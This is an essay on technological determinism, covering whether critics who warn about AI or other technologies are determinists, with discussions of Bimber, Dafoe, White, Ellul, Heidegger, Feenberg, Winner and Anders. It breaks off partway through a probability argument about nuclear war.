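# Technological Determinism, Pessimism about Technology, and AI Risk Forecasting

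## Technological determinism and the argument against pessimist critics

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by a logic of its own, or that it fixes how society changes, or both. Reference works commonly trace the idea to the American economist Thorstein Veblen. Heilbroner's *Do Machines Make History?* opens with an older statement by Karl Marx, that the hand-mill gives you a society with a feudal lord and the steam-mill gives you one with an industrial capitalist. Most historians and sociologists of technology now reject the view, and people use the term mainly as an accusation. Its most common targets include people who warn that some technology is leading to disaster.

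Critics have repeatedly accused people who warn about artificial intelligence of technological determinism. In June 2023, Norman Lewis's essay *The problem with AI apocalypticism*, in the British online magazine Spiked, attacked a one-sentence statement published that week by the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit. The statement called for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported it. Lewis called the fear behind it "an extreme form of technological determinism". He wrote that those who hold it assume technology alone determines how society develops, and forget that technologies have changed societies only where people adopted them and adapted them to their needs. He also thought the fear was harmful, because experts who portray humanity as powerless teach everyone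 else to expect little.

### The charge in five steps

Lewis does not set his argument out as premises. Put in order, it and others like it run as follows.

1. The critic predicts that a technology will bring disaster.
2. Such a prediction is warranted only if something other than human choice fixes the technology's course and its effects.
3. Nothing other than human choice fixes them: people decide what to build, adopt, alter and abandon.
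4. So the prediction is unwarranted.
5. Believing the prediction also does harm, because people who think an outcome settled stop trying to change it.

In this report, "the determinism charge" means this argument, "critic" means the person who warns about technology, and "accuser" means the person who brings the charge. Steps 1 to 4 concern evidence, while step 5 concerns the effect of a belief on those who hold it. A prediction may paralyse people or rouse them whether or not it is true.

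Lewis conflates determinism with pessimism, which makes his criticism somewhat inconsistent. He calls people who warn about AI fatalists, but he also complains that they want new laws, and people who believe that nothing can change a technology's course do not normally ask lawmakers to change it. He reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI asked the US Senate for regulation in May 2023, and that an open letter two months earlier had called for a halt in the training of AI systems.

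Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) offers an accuser an answer to this. It argues that politicians and engineers leave the public only a defensive role, because they treat AI as a force arriving from outside and then discuss what "guardrails" to put around it, when a society could be deciding what should drive the technology in the first place. This is a fair criticism of how narrow many proposals are, but it is much milder than the complaint in step 2, because a person who asks for guardrails thinks they would change something.

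A good deal of historical research supports step 3. From the 1980s, sociologists such as Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker studied in detail how inventions developed, an approach called social constructivism, and found disputes where textbooks had shown steady progress. Victorian cyclists, for example, disagreed about what a bicycle was for. Athletic young men liked the speed of the high front wheel, other riders saw a machine that pitched them over the handlebars, and the low "safety" bicycle won only after years of rivalry between designs. In *Small, but Determined*, a study of how promoters of nanotechnology talk about its future, Mody (2004) argues that if engineering choices can be interpreted in more than one way, no purely technical logic can settle a design. Philip Brey's *Social Constructivism for Philosophers of Technology* adds that innovation does not follow a straight path from theory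 to application to public use.

These studies show that the details of technologies could have been different. It is harder to tell from a history of one machine whether the broad direction of technology could have been too.

Leo Marx, a historian of American culture, is the usual authority for step 5. In a passage that The New Atlantis reprinted, he objected to the grammar of a stock textbook sentence, that the cotton-picking machine transformed southern agriculture and sent black farm workers north. The machine is the subject of the verb, so the sentence leaves out the landowners, employers and laws that had a part in the upheaval. He thought this habit was politically harmful. The Frailest Thing's *Leo Marx and Jacques Ellul on Technological Determinism* (2011) quotes him as saying that determinist belief deepens citizens' "gathering sense of political impotence" and relieves them of burdensome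 decisions. Dotson (2015) takes up the same worry and asks which everyday experiences lead people to regard a technology as obligatory or unavoidable.

Marx and Dotson wrote about popular faith in technology at least as much as about warnings against it. Their argument would apply to an optimistic advertisement as well as to a pessimistic forecast, so it is odd to use it against pessimists in particular.

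The remaining step is step 2, which the argument depends on most and which is defended least. Accusers rarely argue for it and instead rely on the word "determinism", so the meaning of that word matters.

### Two claims under one name

Mody borrows Bijker's definition of technological determinism, which combines two claims. The first is that technology develops autonomously, by an internal logic in which what comes next depends only on engineering considerations. The second is that technology determines how a society organises itself. Bijker notes that the two claims tend to be held together, since anyone who thinks of technology as coming before society can easily think that it develops without society's help.

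The claim that technology develops autonomously and the claim that it shapes society are nonetheless independent. Someone might believe that no government can change the path along which computer chips improve, and also that Sweden and North Korea will use the same chips very differently. That person accepts the first claim but not the second. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who has worked on this debate since his doctorate, gave examples of the reverse from city planning in a February 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation. The straight boulevards of Paris let cavalry reach rioters quickly. Robert Moses, the New York planner, allegedly built bridges too low for buses, so that people without cars, many of them black, could not get to the beach. In these stories, people chose the designs for political reasons, and the designs then constrained others for generations.

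A prediction of disaster usually depends on both parts of technological determinism, autonomy and social effect, because the dangerous technology has to arrive and then do its damage. Someone who accuses pessimists of determinism therefore needs to refute only one part. Lewis disputes social effect, while the historians of the bicycle mostly dispute autonomy.

### Bimber's accounts, and hard and soft determinism

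The political scientist Bruce Bimber made the best-known attempt to clarify the term "technological determinism." In *Does Technology Drive History?* (1994), a volume edited by Merritt Roe Smith and Leo Marx, he found that writers used the term for three quite different accounts.

On the norm-based account, technology seems to run by itself because people have stopped arguing about what it is for. Engineers, managers and officials judge every proposal by efficiency or output, and those standards crowd out moral and political ones. People still make every decision in the process, and a society could in principle resume the debate about what technology is for.

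The law-like account, which Bimber called nomological, is far stricter. Swer (2014), in *Determining technology*, quotes Bimber's formula that, given the state of technology and the laws of nature, "there is only one future course of social change". The account holds that laws, not human will, determine history, and that technology plays a necessary part in determining it.

According to the account from unintended consequences, people choose freely and carefully but cannot foresee what an invention will do, so they repeatedly end up in situations they never intended. Langdon Winner, a political theorist whose books shaped this literature, wrote of a sea of unintended consequences.

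Bimber thought that only the law-like account counted as technological determinism. The norm-based account is about culture and could change with it, while unintended consequences make the future less predictable, which is close to the opposite of determinism. Unintended consequences also undermine any claim to know that the surprises will be bad. Swer grants that the strict definition is clear but objects that it is useless, because it describes a position that "hardly anyone has ever advocated" and excludes most of the theories that people call determinist. *Machinations on Politics and Technology* makes the same remark about the whole doctrine, that it is hard to find anyone who straightforwardly holds it. Swer prefers a looser historical sense, in which technology shapes, limits or decides social change without following any necessary path.

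The definition of "determinism" affects both whom the charge applies to and whether step 3 refutes them. A determinist in the strict sense thinks that human choice makes no independent difference. Step 3 refutes that view, but few critics hold it. Many critics are determinists in one of the looser senses, perhaps including Jacques Ellul and Martin Heidegger, the philosophers whom accusers name most often. But a determinist in a looser sense already agrees that people choose, so pointing this out does not refute him. The charge looks strong when the accuser uses a loose sense to call a critic a determinist and the strict sense to refute him.

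As editors, Smith and Leo Marx drew a simpler distinction between hard and soft determinism. Hard determinists think technology itself has the power to bring about change, and that its advance makes certain outcomes unavoidable. Soft determinists treat technology as one strong force among economic, political and cultural ones, and regard its history as a history of human actions. Mody puts Thomas Hughes, the historian of electric power, towards the soft end. Hughes held that a large technical system acquires "momentum" as it grows. It draws in companies, standards, institutions and many people with a stake in keeping it, until it appears to move by itself. This appearance depends entirely on the support society has given it. Dafoe's example in the 80,000 Hours interview is American suburbs, because a city that has spread out around the car cannot easily develop a walkable centre later.

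Momentum, unlike hard determinism, implies that timing matters. A system is easiest to steer while it is small, but that is also when people know least about what it will do.

Mody summarizes the volume's answer to the question in its title as "not really". The reviewer in The Frailest Thing's *Does Technology Drive History?* was less sure that the question was settled. In the reviewer's reading, the term "technological determinism" keeps coming back because it is a poor name for something people do observe but nobody has yet described well.

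### How competition can give technology a direction

In 2015 Dafoe proposed military-economic adaptationism, an attempt to explain how technology could have a direction over centuries even though, from day to day, one sees only people making decisions. He later restated the mechanism to 80,000 Hours.

1. A new technology appears that would give its users some advantage in wealth or in arms.
2. Every group is free to take it up or leave it alone, and groups differ in what they want.
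3. At least one group takes it up and gains the advantage.
4. That group now presses on its neighbours, by outselling them or by threatening them.
5. The neighbours either adopt the technology as well or lose land, trade and people to those who did.
6. After enough rounds, the ways of life that remain are mostly ones that use the technology.

Nothing in the list requires that anyone lack free will, or that the technology have aims. A piece of arithmetic (an illustration, not Dafoe's own) shows how far this goes. Suppose societies that adopt some technology hold a tenth of the world's resources and societies that refuse it hold the rest. Suppose too that nobody ever changes sides, and that the adopters' resources grow by a factor of 1.03 a year relative to the refusers'. After *t* years the adopters' share is

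0.1 × 1.03^*t* ÷ (0.1 × 1.03^*t* + 0.9).

The share reaches 68% after a century and 98% after two. Every society has done what it wanted throughout, yet the world has moved in a direction that societies that started with nine-tenths of the resources declined. With a yearly factor of 1.005, the share after a century is only about 15%. The strength of the mechanism therefore depends on the size of the advantage and the intensity of competition, neither of which is fixed.

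History can move faster than the arithmetic implies, because people see defeat coming. Dafoe calls this "vicarious selection", a term he takes from a historian of aviation. Aircraft designers test wings in a wind tunnel so that the bad ones fail there instead of in a crash. Governments and firms likewise imagine what would happen if they fell behind, and adopt the technology before anyone forces them to.

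Dafoe's main case is Japan. The Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled for some 250 years, gathered the country's gunsmiths in one place and paid them not to make guns, which protected a social order with the samurai at its top. Japan retreated from firearms for about two centuries, though Dafoe's claim that it lost the technology altogether is probably too strong, since some gunmaking continued. In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry arrived from the United States with steamships that could move against the wind, and demonstrated what their cannon could do to the shore. He left white flags for the Japanese to raise when they wanted a bombardment to stop, and told them he would return the following year with more ships. Fifteen years of upheaval followed, ending in the Meiji Restoration and a deliberate programme of learning everything useful that the West knew.

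The Japanese made a choice about technology and kept to it for generations, so hard determinism is false in their case. But they could do this only while no stronger power wanted to interfere. Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, pointed out that being surrounded by sea gave them much of that time, and that a people on the open steppe would have had far less.

Dafoe's British example is milder. Britain long kept small local power stations, which according to Hughes suited its preference for local government, and replaced them with a national grid when war made the extra cost intolerable. In the interview, Dafoe places the change in the Second World War, but Parliament had already legislated for a national grid in 1926, so the First World War more likely prompted it.

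Dafoe says that few cases are as clear as Japan. In most of them, people have absorbed the competitive pressure so thoroughly that a historian could just as well credit an ideology of growth or national greatness. Any argument from selection also risks defining "useful" as "whatever survived", which would make the theory impossible to disprove. The theory avoids this problem where the advantage can be identified beforehand, as with steam and heavy guns, but that is harder with, say, the layout of a housing estate. Wiblin objected that Britain has nuclear weapons and friendly neighbours, so military competition with countries such as France hardly affects how it plans its towns. Dafoe agreed that military competition has weakened a great deal in modern times, but held that talk of falling behind an adversary still influences domestic politics.

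Christopher Bertram made a related argument earlier, in *International Competition in Historical Materialism*, where he used competition between societies to repair Karl Marx's theory that productive technology tends to advance. He argued that a higher level of technology makes a state or culture more likely to survive, a claim that allows for exceptions.

The mechanism selects for competitive advantage, which need not be good for anyone. Dafoe notes that farming spread across the world, although the evidence suggests that it left the median person less healthy for a very long time. A critic can therefore believe that everyone involved is choosing freely and still expect harm from a technology, citing competition as the reason.

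The mechanism also shows where a remedy would have to act. A single group that abstains will probably just be replaced, but if the competitors bind one another, or if some authority can make adoption unprofitable, step 3 or step 4 of the sequence fails and the pressure ends. Dafoe makes a related point in reply to step 5 of the determinism charge, the complaint that talk of inevitability deprives citizens of agency. He says that people who want to change history need to know where the structure will resist them, and that a naive picture of what is possible wastes their effort.

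### Causal determinism, fatalism, inevitable inventions and conditional forecasts

Accusers often treat several other ideas as if they were technological determinism.

Causal determinism is the thesis that the state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes everything that happens afterwards, including human decisions. It gives technology no special place, since it applies to treaties and love affairs as much as to engines. Decisions can still shape the future under this thesis, because they can be among its causes. Swer blames much of the confusion in this literature on writers who switch between this sense of "determinism" and the historical one.

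Fatalism says that an outcome will come about whatever anyone does. An ancient version, known as the lazy argument, held that if you are fated to recover from an illness, you will recover whether or not you send for a doctor, so there is no point in sending for one. According to Cicero, the Stoic Chrysippus replied that the recovery and the sending for the doctor might be fated together. On his view, the future can be fixed and still depend on what we do. Fatalism, rather than a fixed future alone, would justify giving up, and step 5 of the charge assumes that the critic's audience hears fatalism.

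The belief that one particular invention was bound to appear is narrower than either. Dafoe believes something like this about neural networks, the technique behind today's AI. In the interview, he argues that the insight about how to train them came well before computing was cheap enough for it to have much effect. Once computing was that cheap, any doctoral student could try the idea, so somebody would soon have found it. If he is right, the invention was almost certain to appear within some window of time, but we could not infer from this who would own it, how fast they would push it, or what laws they would work under.

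A conditional forecast is a forecast of what happens if stated conditions hold, for example if nobody slows development. Some notation helps to show how it differs from fatalism. Let *D* be the disaster and let *a* stand for any course of action open to people. The fatalist holds that

P(*D* | *a*) = 1 for every *a*.

Someone who makes a conditional forecast claims only that P(*D* | *a*₀) is high, where *a*₀ is a particular course, usually the present one. She may think that P(*D* | *a*₁) is close to zero for some other course *a*₁, and may be making the forecast solely for that reason.

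Step 2 of the charge fails for conditional forecasts. Facts about speed and bends justify the warning "If you keep driving at this speed you will miss the bend", even though the driver can brake.

An accuser may answer that many critics predict disaster outright, with no "if". This is true, and some of them deserve criticism for dropping the condition. But step 2 does not hold even for them. An unconditional forecast is an average over the things people might do,

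P(*D*) = Σ P(*D* | *a*) × P(*a*),

and P(*a*) is a judgement about what they will in fact choose. Forecasters make such judgements all the time without supposing that anyone lacks a choice. Pollsters predict elections, and insurers predict next year's road deaths fairly closely although nearly every one of those deaths depends on something a driver decided. A critic who says "we could stop this, and I do not think we will" has contradicted nothing in step 3.

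What remains for the accuser is a perfectly good empirical argument: the critic has underestimated how often people change course, or overestimated the harm if they do not. But that argument needs evidence about people and machines, and the word "determinism" supplies none. (Lewis does offer some separate reasons of this kind, chiefly his view that the ChatGPT of 2023 understood nothing. They would stand or fall in the same way if nobody had ever heard of determinism.)

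The treatment of Bernie Sanders in Technology and Society shows how easily a conditional forecast can be confused with determinism. In October 2025 the US senator released a video lecture titled "AI could wipe out the working class", which gave a figure of perhaps 100 million jobs lost within ten years. The article describes the opening of the lecture as wholly deterministic, but it also reports that Sanders thinks the outcome can be avoided with a 32-hour week without loss of pay, higher taxes on the wealthy and public health insurance that does not depend on a job. His forecast is therefore conditional, and he states the conditions. The article later calls warnings about technology in general deterministic because they hold that only forceful intervention can limit the peril. But a view on which intervention can limit the peril is neither fatalism nor Bimber's law-like determinism. It may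 well assume that AI will arrive in some form, and one can reasonably object to that assumption without labelling the whole view deterministic.

### The stirrup and feudalism

The standard historical example of technological determinism is the historian Lynn White's argument, in *Medieval Technology and Social Change* (1962), that feudalism in western Europe grew out of the stirrup. It is a useful test because the evidence is old and people have little stake in the answer. A rider without stirrups who drives a lance into an enemy risks falling backwards off his horse. With stirrups, he can hold the lance under his arm and strike with the whole weight of the charging animal. White thought that Charles Martel, the ruler of the Franks, understood this in the 730s. Warhorses and armour were expensive, so Martel seized church land and granted it to followers who owed him mounted service in return.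 In White's account, these grants created a class of landed warriors and much of the feudal order.

Mody cites White's claim about the stirrup as a stark version of determinist thinking, now too simple even to provoke discussion. Measured against the definitions, it looks like soft determinism at most. White made no claim about autonomy, because he did not say that the stirrup had to come to Europe from Asia, only that it did. He also did not hold the law-like view, since he observed that the Anglo-Saxons had stirrups too and kept fighting on foot, so the same device led to different societies. He concluded that a new device opens a door without compelling anyone to go through it. This is in substance the famous line that Dafoe likes to answer. Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that technology merely opens the door, and "it's military economic competition that forces us through".

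Dafoe's mechanism even seems to fit White's story better than White's own summary does. The Franks adopted the useful technology and the English did not. In 1066 the Normans, who had also adopted it, beat an English army that fought on foot at Hastings with their cavalry and took the country.

Peter Sawyer and Rodney Hilton challenged the book's facts in a severe review soon after it appeared. *Technological determinism*, an encyclopedia article, reports that they found the evidence about technical progress scanty and thought English and Norman methods of fighting in the eleventh century were not so very different. The second objection is central because the book's case relied on the contrast between the two armies to show that the stirrup made a difference. Later historians have added that Frankish graves of Martel's time contain few stirrups, and that cavalry charges with the lance held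 under the arm became usual only centuries after him. Riders in China and on the steppe also used stirrups long before the Franks did, but did not develop feudalism of the French kind.

The example therefore fails as history. Sawyer and Hilton could show this from how the English fought, without relying on a general principle that people are free. Likewise, anyone who wants to dismiss a prediction of technological disaster as determinist has to look at the particular technology, the advantage it gives and the people competing for it.

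### Techno-pessimism and catastrophism

Techno-pessimism is the judgement that the harms of technology outweigh its benefits, or will outweigh them. Someone can make this judgement and still think that people could have changed the outcome. Swer complains that writers on technology sort each other into two camps and put pessimists, determinists and enemies of technology in the same one. The engineer Samuel Florman, for instance, classed Ellul and the American critic Lewis Mumford as "antitechnologists", whom he defined as people who believe technology is the root of all evil.

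Determinism and pessimism about technology don't always go together. Some determinists are optimists, such as the nanotechnology promoters Mody describes. They argued that living cells are already molecular machines, that science would inevitably learn to copy them, and that the copies would inevitably transform the world. Their argument is closer to hard determinism than anything Sanders says in his lecture. Sanders is pessimistic about AI under present policies, but he lists policies that he thinks would change the outcome.

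Catastrophism is the view that thinking about the future should start from technological disaster as its central fact. A catastrophist need not be a techno-pessimist, since someone can expect great good from a technology and still think that every discussion of it should begin with the possibility of ruin. Altman and Hassabis signed a one-sentence statement about extinction while running two of the companies that build the AI systems it concerns. Lewis argues that such support has "little to do with the technology itself" and comes from an elite that has lost its belief in human agency. This accusation differs from the charge of determinism because it concerns the state of mind of the people giving the warning, and it could be true even if all their forecasts were sound.

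## Whether pessimist philosophers of technology are determinists

Forecasting disaster does not require determinism, but a forecaster may still be a determinist. Jacques Ellul, Martin Heidegger, Günther Anders and Paul Virilio are all known for their pessimism, and critics tend to assume that they also believed humans cannot choose the course of technology. All four wrote passages that suggest this belief and others that are hard to reconcile with it, so the charge of determinism needs to be checked separately for each author.

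### Ellul's forecast and its conditions

Ellul (1912–1994) taught the history of institutions at Bordeaux and wrote theology as well as sociology. His main book on technology appeared in French in 1954 and in English in 1964, as *The Technological Society*. Its subject is "technique", which he defined as all the methods, in every field of activity, that people have arrived at by reasoning and that are the most efficient available at the time. Assembly lines, filing systems and propaganda campaigns are all examples. In *The Technological System*, Ellul (1980) was still criticizing French intellectuals for copying the English habit of saying "technology" when they meant technique.

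He thought that technique had slipped out of human direction, and his explanation involves nothing stranger than people preferring what works.

1. People compare two ways of doing something by a result they can measure, such as yield, speed or cost.
2. The measurement settles the matter, because hardly anyone will defend the worse method. Ellul refused to call this a choice.
3. The winning method creates difficulties of its own, and people look for another technique to deal with them. Cars bring traffic jams, and traffic jams bring traffic engineers.
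4. Methods from different fields combine, so each new one opens the way to several more.
5. Moral and religious objections stop counting for much, since they do nothing to improve the result.

Ellul called the growth in steps 3 and 4 "self-augmentation", in which thousands of technicians add small improvements and nobody plans the total. He used "autonomy" to mean the condition that step 5 leads to, in which people judge technique only by its own standards. He added two laws, that technical progress within a civilisation is irreversible and that it tends to be geometric. Counting combinations, though not Ellul's own example, helps explain the second law. Ten methods can form 45 pairs and twenty can form 190, and if they can combine in groups of any size, every additional method doubles the number of possible groups. Most of those groups would be useless, though, and someone has to be willing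 to pay for the others.

So far this resembles Bimber's norm-based account, in which people make all the decisions but judge by efficiency alone. Ellul often went further, writing that there can be no human autonomy in the face of technical autonomy, and that man has become a device for recording which method did best. Matlack (2014) reports in *Confronting the Technological Society* that at a 1962 conference the Jesuit priest Walter Ong agreed with much of Ellul's essay but said that Ellul "makes technology a Frankenstein's monster".

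Ellul answered this kind of complaint in his foreword to the American edition. He denied trying to prove that human beings lack freedom. He thought people today were constrained by different things than their ancestors were, but no more constrained overall. He also wrote that events would go as the book describes if people gave up responsibility for their values and aimed only to adapt and get on. He named three things that would prove him wrong: a general war that destroyed technological society, an intervention by God, or enough people recognising the threat and deciding to change the course of events.

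Someone who calls Ellul a determinist can object that the condition is a formality. In Matlack's summary, the technical complex suppresses the conditions under which a solution seems possible. If schools, advertisers and governments all train people to adapt, the awakening that Ellul hopes for is not very likely. In the notation for conditional forecasts, he thinks that P(*D* | *a*₁) is low for a course *a*₁ on which people resist, and that P(*a*₁) is low too. This belief is discouraging, but it is an estimate of what people will do, and evidence can count against it. In November 1978, for example, Austrians voted by 50.5% to 49.5% not to open a completed nuclear power station at Zwentendorf, and it never started up. Ellul himself campaigned in the 1970s against a government plan to develop the Aquitaine coast for tourism, which suggests that he did not think resistance was always futile.

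The charge of determinism is therefore partly true of Ellul. It fits many sentences of the 1954 text but not the position he set out in the foreword. By 1980 he had moved further from determinism, writing that the technological system is not closed and that a society like the computer-run city in Jean-Luc Godard's film *Alphaville* will never come about. He also warned against treating technologies as if they were people, which is roughly what Ong had accused him of doing.

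### Heidegger on enframing and the saving power

Ellul described how people choose methods. In his 1954 essay *The Question Concerning Technology*, Heidegger asked how things appear to people before they choose anything.

Heidegger accepts the ordinary definition of technology as a human activity and a means to an end, but thinks it misses what is peculiar to modern technology. A windmill turns when the wind blows and stores no energy, whereas a mining company regards a stretch of land as a deposit of coal, to stockpile until someone wants heat. An old wooden bridge over the Rhine left it a river, but once a hydroelectric plant is built there, the river appears as a supplier of water pressure. Heidegger calls things that appear this way, as stock waiting for the next order, "standing-reserve". People come close to appearing this way too when managers talk of "human resources" or of a clinic's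 supply of patients. He uses "enframing" (in German, *Ge-stell*) for the way of appearing that turns everything into standing-reserve.

Much of what Heidegger says about enframing sounds determinist. Human beings build power stations, but he thinks they have no control over how reality shows itself to them. A forester may walk the same path as his grandfather, yet the timber industry now commands him, "whether he knows it or not", because paper mills need cellulose. Heidegger holds that enframing is older than machines, since seventeenth-century physicists already treated nature as a set of forces to calculate. He concludes that human activity "can never directly counter this danger". In an interview that *Der Spiegel* published after his death in 1976, he said that only a god could still save us.

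Yet Heidegger plainly rejects determinism in the same essay. He says that history sends people along a particular way of experiencing things, but that this sending is "never a fate that compels". He contrasts his view with the common talk of technology as the fate of the age, where "fate" means a course that nobody can alter. He thinks people who push blindly on with technology and people who curse it as the devil's work suffer from the same compulsion.

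Heidegger's argument for hope builds on a line by the poet Hölderlin, that where danger is, a saving power also grows. Enframing is one way things can appear, and there have been others. The greatest danger is that people will forget this and take standing-reserve for the whole of reality. But someone who recognises enframing as one way among several no longer makes this mistake, and has noticed that human beings have a part in how things come to appear. So paying close attention to the danger is the start of the way out. He suggests that art could take this further, because the Greeks used one word, *techne*, for both craft and fine art, but he adds that nobody can tell whether it will.

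The charge of determinism fits Heidegger awkwardly from the start, because he barely predicts a disaster in the ordinary sense. He says that the threat does not come primarily from lethal machines. On his view, a peaceful world with clean power and good hospitals could be as badly affected as any other if everything in it appeared as stock to be used.

Commentators disagree about how much freedom Heidegger leaves people. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Martin Heidegger on Technology* (2025) takes him to mean that people become free by learning to set technology aside when it is out of place, such as on a first date, but notes that whether enframing permits this is debatable. The doubt seems justified, because putting a phone in a drawer is much easier than ceasing to regard the evening as time that one has to use well.

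The charge of determinism is only partly true of Heidegger, too. He denies that the future is fixed, so he is not a strict determinist, but he places the origin of the technological outlook, and probably its end, beyond deliberate human control. Pointing out that people decide what to build, adopt and abandon does not refute him, because he agrees that they do but doubts that such decisions can change this outlook. A critic would have to show that ordinary design decisions can change what technology is to the people who live with it.

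### Feenberg's objection and the French Minitel

Andrew Feenberg, an American philosopher who studied under Herbert Marcuse, tries to show this. In *Questioning Technology* (1999), he objects that Heidegger and Ellul gave technology a single essence, described so abstractly that Heidegger cannot tell electricity from atomic bombs. If all modern technology is essentially the same, citizens can only put up with it or wait for a new age. Feenberg thinks their account describes half of what happens. Engineers do have to take things out of their surroundings and reduce them to a few useful properties, but designers and users then fit the result into people's lives, which they can do in many ways.

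One of Feenberg's main examples is the Minitel, a small terminal through which French households used an online service called Teletel, years before the web. *From Information to Communication* tells its history, drawing on French research of the time. In 1978 two civil servants, Simon Nora and Alain Minc, reported to the French president that combining computers and telephones would change society as radically as the industrial revolution had. The state telephone company then set out to bring the "information age" to every home and gave the terminals away, on the pretext of providing an electronic directory. It delivered the first 4,000 in 1981 and had distributed more than five million by 1991.

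The planners had expected people to look things up. Subscribers consulted the directory regularly but made little use of the other data. In 1982 hackers took over the technical support channel of an information service called Grétel and used it to exchange messages with other connected users. *From the Information Age to the Communication Age*, a shorter account, describes the owners as furious at first, but in his longer account Feenberg suspects that they only pretended to resist. They soon adopted the hackers' invention and made a fortune from it. Other firms copied them, often for erotic chat, and by 1987 messaging accounted for 40% of domestic traffic hours. In 1986 students coordinated a national strike through the messaging service of the newspaper *Libération*.

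Britain had introduced a similar system, Prestel, three years before France introduced Teletel. Prestel's users had to buy a decoder for their television sets, and outside companies could not at first connect their own computers to it. After five years it had 76,000 subscribers. Teletel used no technology that other countries lacked, so the technology cannot explain why it alone succeeded. The comparison is good evidence against the claim that a technology determines its social effects.

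A defender of Ellul would argue that the users did change what the network was for, but that the operators kept the change because it brought in revenue, which they already used to measure success. IEEE Spectrum's *Minitel* explains that the telephone company's Kiosk system billed the users, paid the firms that ran the services and kept a share. Messaging flourished in a system where traffic made money, as Ellul would have predicted. The users also didn't decide whether every home should have a terminal, since the state had settled that before they began using the network.

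Heidegger's essay already contains an answer to Feenberg. He says that enframing is not a genus that includes turbines and radio transmitters in the way that "tree" includes oaks and beeches, so the existence of differently designed devices is not evidence against him. He could even have used the Minitel as an example of human beings on call. Its chat services asked each newcomer to choose a pseudonym and fill in a "curriculum vitae", so that other people could look through whoever was connected and pick a suitable partner.

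But this answer makes Heidegger's thesis much less informative. If looking up train times and falling into conversation with a stranger both count as enframing, it is unclear what any public could do with a machine that would not count. No redesign could then be evidence against his thesis, because it would apply equally to all of them. It may still be a true description of modern life, but nobody could use it to predict which technologies will do harm.

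Ellul's theory is more open to counterexamples, because he made claims about what people will and won't do. The Minitel shows that he underrated users, but it is weaker evidence that societies can choose their general direction. France shut the service down in 2012, after its users had moved to the web, much as Dafoe's account of competition between societies would predict. Users of the Arpanet, the American research network that preceded the internet, had also taken to sending each other mail, which its designers had not planned as a main use. People on different networks in different countries made much the same unplanned use of them, perhaps because people like to talk to each other. One could have forecast that with some confidence without assuming technological determinism.

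### Winner: losing control by not deciding

Langdon Winner read Ellul closely and adopted much of his thinking. His *Autonomous Technology* (1977) has separate sections on determinism and "technological drift", and the difference between them is the core of his position. In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, Winner rejects what he calls "naive technological determinism". He credits people who look for the social circumstances behind a device, but complains that some of them talk as though the device itself made no difference.

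The tomato harvester, an example from that essay, shows how drift works. Researchers at the University of California developed a machine that picks tomatoes in a single pass, and plant breeders supplied tougher, less tasty tomatoes that could survive it. The machine cost more than $50,000, so only large growers could afford it. California had about 4,000 tomato growers in the early 1960s and about 600 in 1973, and by the late 1970s about 32,000 jobs had disappeared. The researchers wanted to improve farming and the growers wanted lower costs. Winner found no plot behind these losses, and nobody ever decided that the state should have fewer growers.

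In *Technologies as Forms of Life* (1983; reprinted as the first chapter of *The Whale and the Reactor*, 1986), Winner writes that people "willingly sleepwalk" through remaking the conditions of their own existence, which he calls technological somnambulism. One cause is the belief that tools are neutral, which suggests that there is nothing to discuss until somebody misuses them. Another is technological determinism. People who think a change is coming anyway see no point in deliberating about it, and then it does come. Winner therefore accepts step 5 of the charge, that belief in inevitability makes people passive, even though he is the sort of critic whom accusers call a determinist.

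Winner also discusses the monster that Ong brought up. In his reading of Mary Shelley's novel, the trouble starts because Frankenstein runs away from his creation and takes no responsibility for it. Frankenstein does lose control of the creature, and it does terrible things, but he didn't have to abandon it.

The charge of determinism fails against Winner. In his account, people lose control of technology because they fail to deliberate, and societies sometimes do deliberate, as Austria did over the Zwentendorf nuclear plant. His theory works less well where people are already paying attention, because deliberation may not be enough to give them control. Two governments in an arms race may debate a weapon long and anxiously and still build it, each because of the other.

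### Anders and the limits of imagination

Anders (1902–1992), a German philosopher who had studied with Heidegger, would have doubted that people could wake up so easily. His essay *Commandments in the Atomic Age* argues that human beings can now make things whose effects they cannot imagine. The essay first appeared in the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* in July 1957, according to the website Aphelis.

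Anders says that everyone once took it for granted that people could imagine far more than they could do, and that technology has reversed this. By his rough estimate, we can repent the murder of one person and may be able to imagine ten deaths, but we can destroy a hundred thousand people without difficulty. Feeling and imagination normally restrain what we do, but they fail at this scale, so he concludes that the larger the deed, the smaller the hindrance. Dawsey (2026) quotes him saying in 1956 that we can bomb hundreds of thousands of people but cannot sufficiently grieve for them. In a later introduction that Aphelis reproduces, Anders says that this gap between what we can do and what we can imagine or feel makes another Hiroshima not just possible but probable.

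The division of labour makes it worse. People assume that the bomb is a matter for politicians and the military and that nobody else is entitled to worry about it, and they easily come to feel that nobody else needs to. Anders replies that no one is competent when the end of the world is at stake. The officials in charge are as unable to imagine it as everyone else.

This is fairly extreme pessimism, but Anders says he does not mean it as defeatism. He tells readers to force their moral imagination to stretch until it matches what they are able to do, and to have the courage to be afraid. He also tells them to "sabotage" every discussion that treats the bomb purely as a matter of tactics, and to own and use only things whose built-in principles of action they could adopt as their own. The whole essay is in the imperative, and it makes little sense to give orders to people who cannot act on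 them.

Anders is most determinist when he argues that even if governments destroyed every atomic weapon, they would still "have" them, because they would know how to make more and nobody can destroy a design. He concludes that mankind will live under the bomb's shadow for ever. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi disputed this in a 1995 article on the "uninvention" of nuclear weapons. They found that weapons designers rely heavily on unwritten judgement, which they learn from one another and from tests. If designing stopped for a generation or two, they concluded, the skill could largely die out and a later programme would have to recreate much of it. Rediscovery would no doubt be easier than the original discovery, but Anders's "for ever" is too strong.

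Even if he were right about the blueprints, catastrophe would not follow. Anders says that the aim cannot be not to have the bomb and has to be never to use it, "although it will always be possible". It can sound as though something that stays possible for ever must happen eventually. Let *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on be the chance of nuclear war in each successive year, given that none has happened before. The chance of getting through *n* years is then

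(1 − *p*₁) × (1 − *p*₂) × … × (1 − *p*ₙ).

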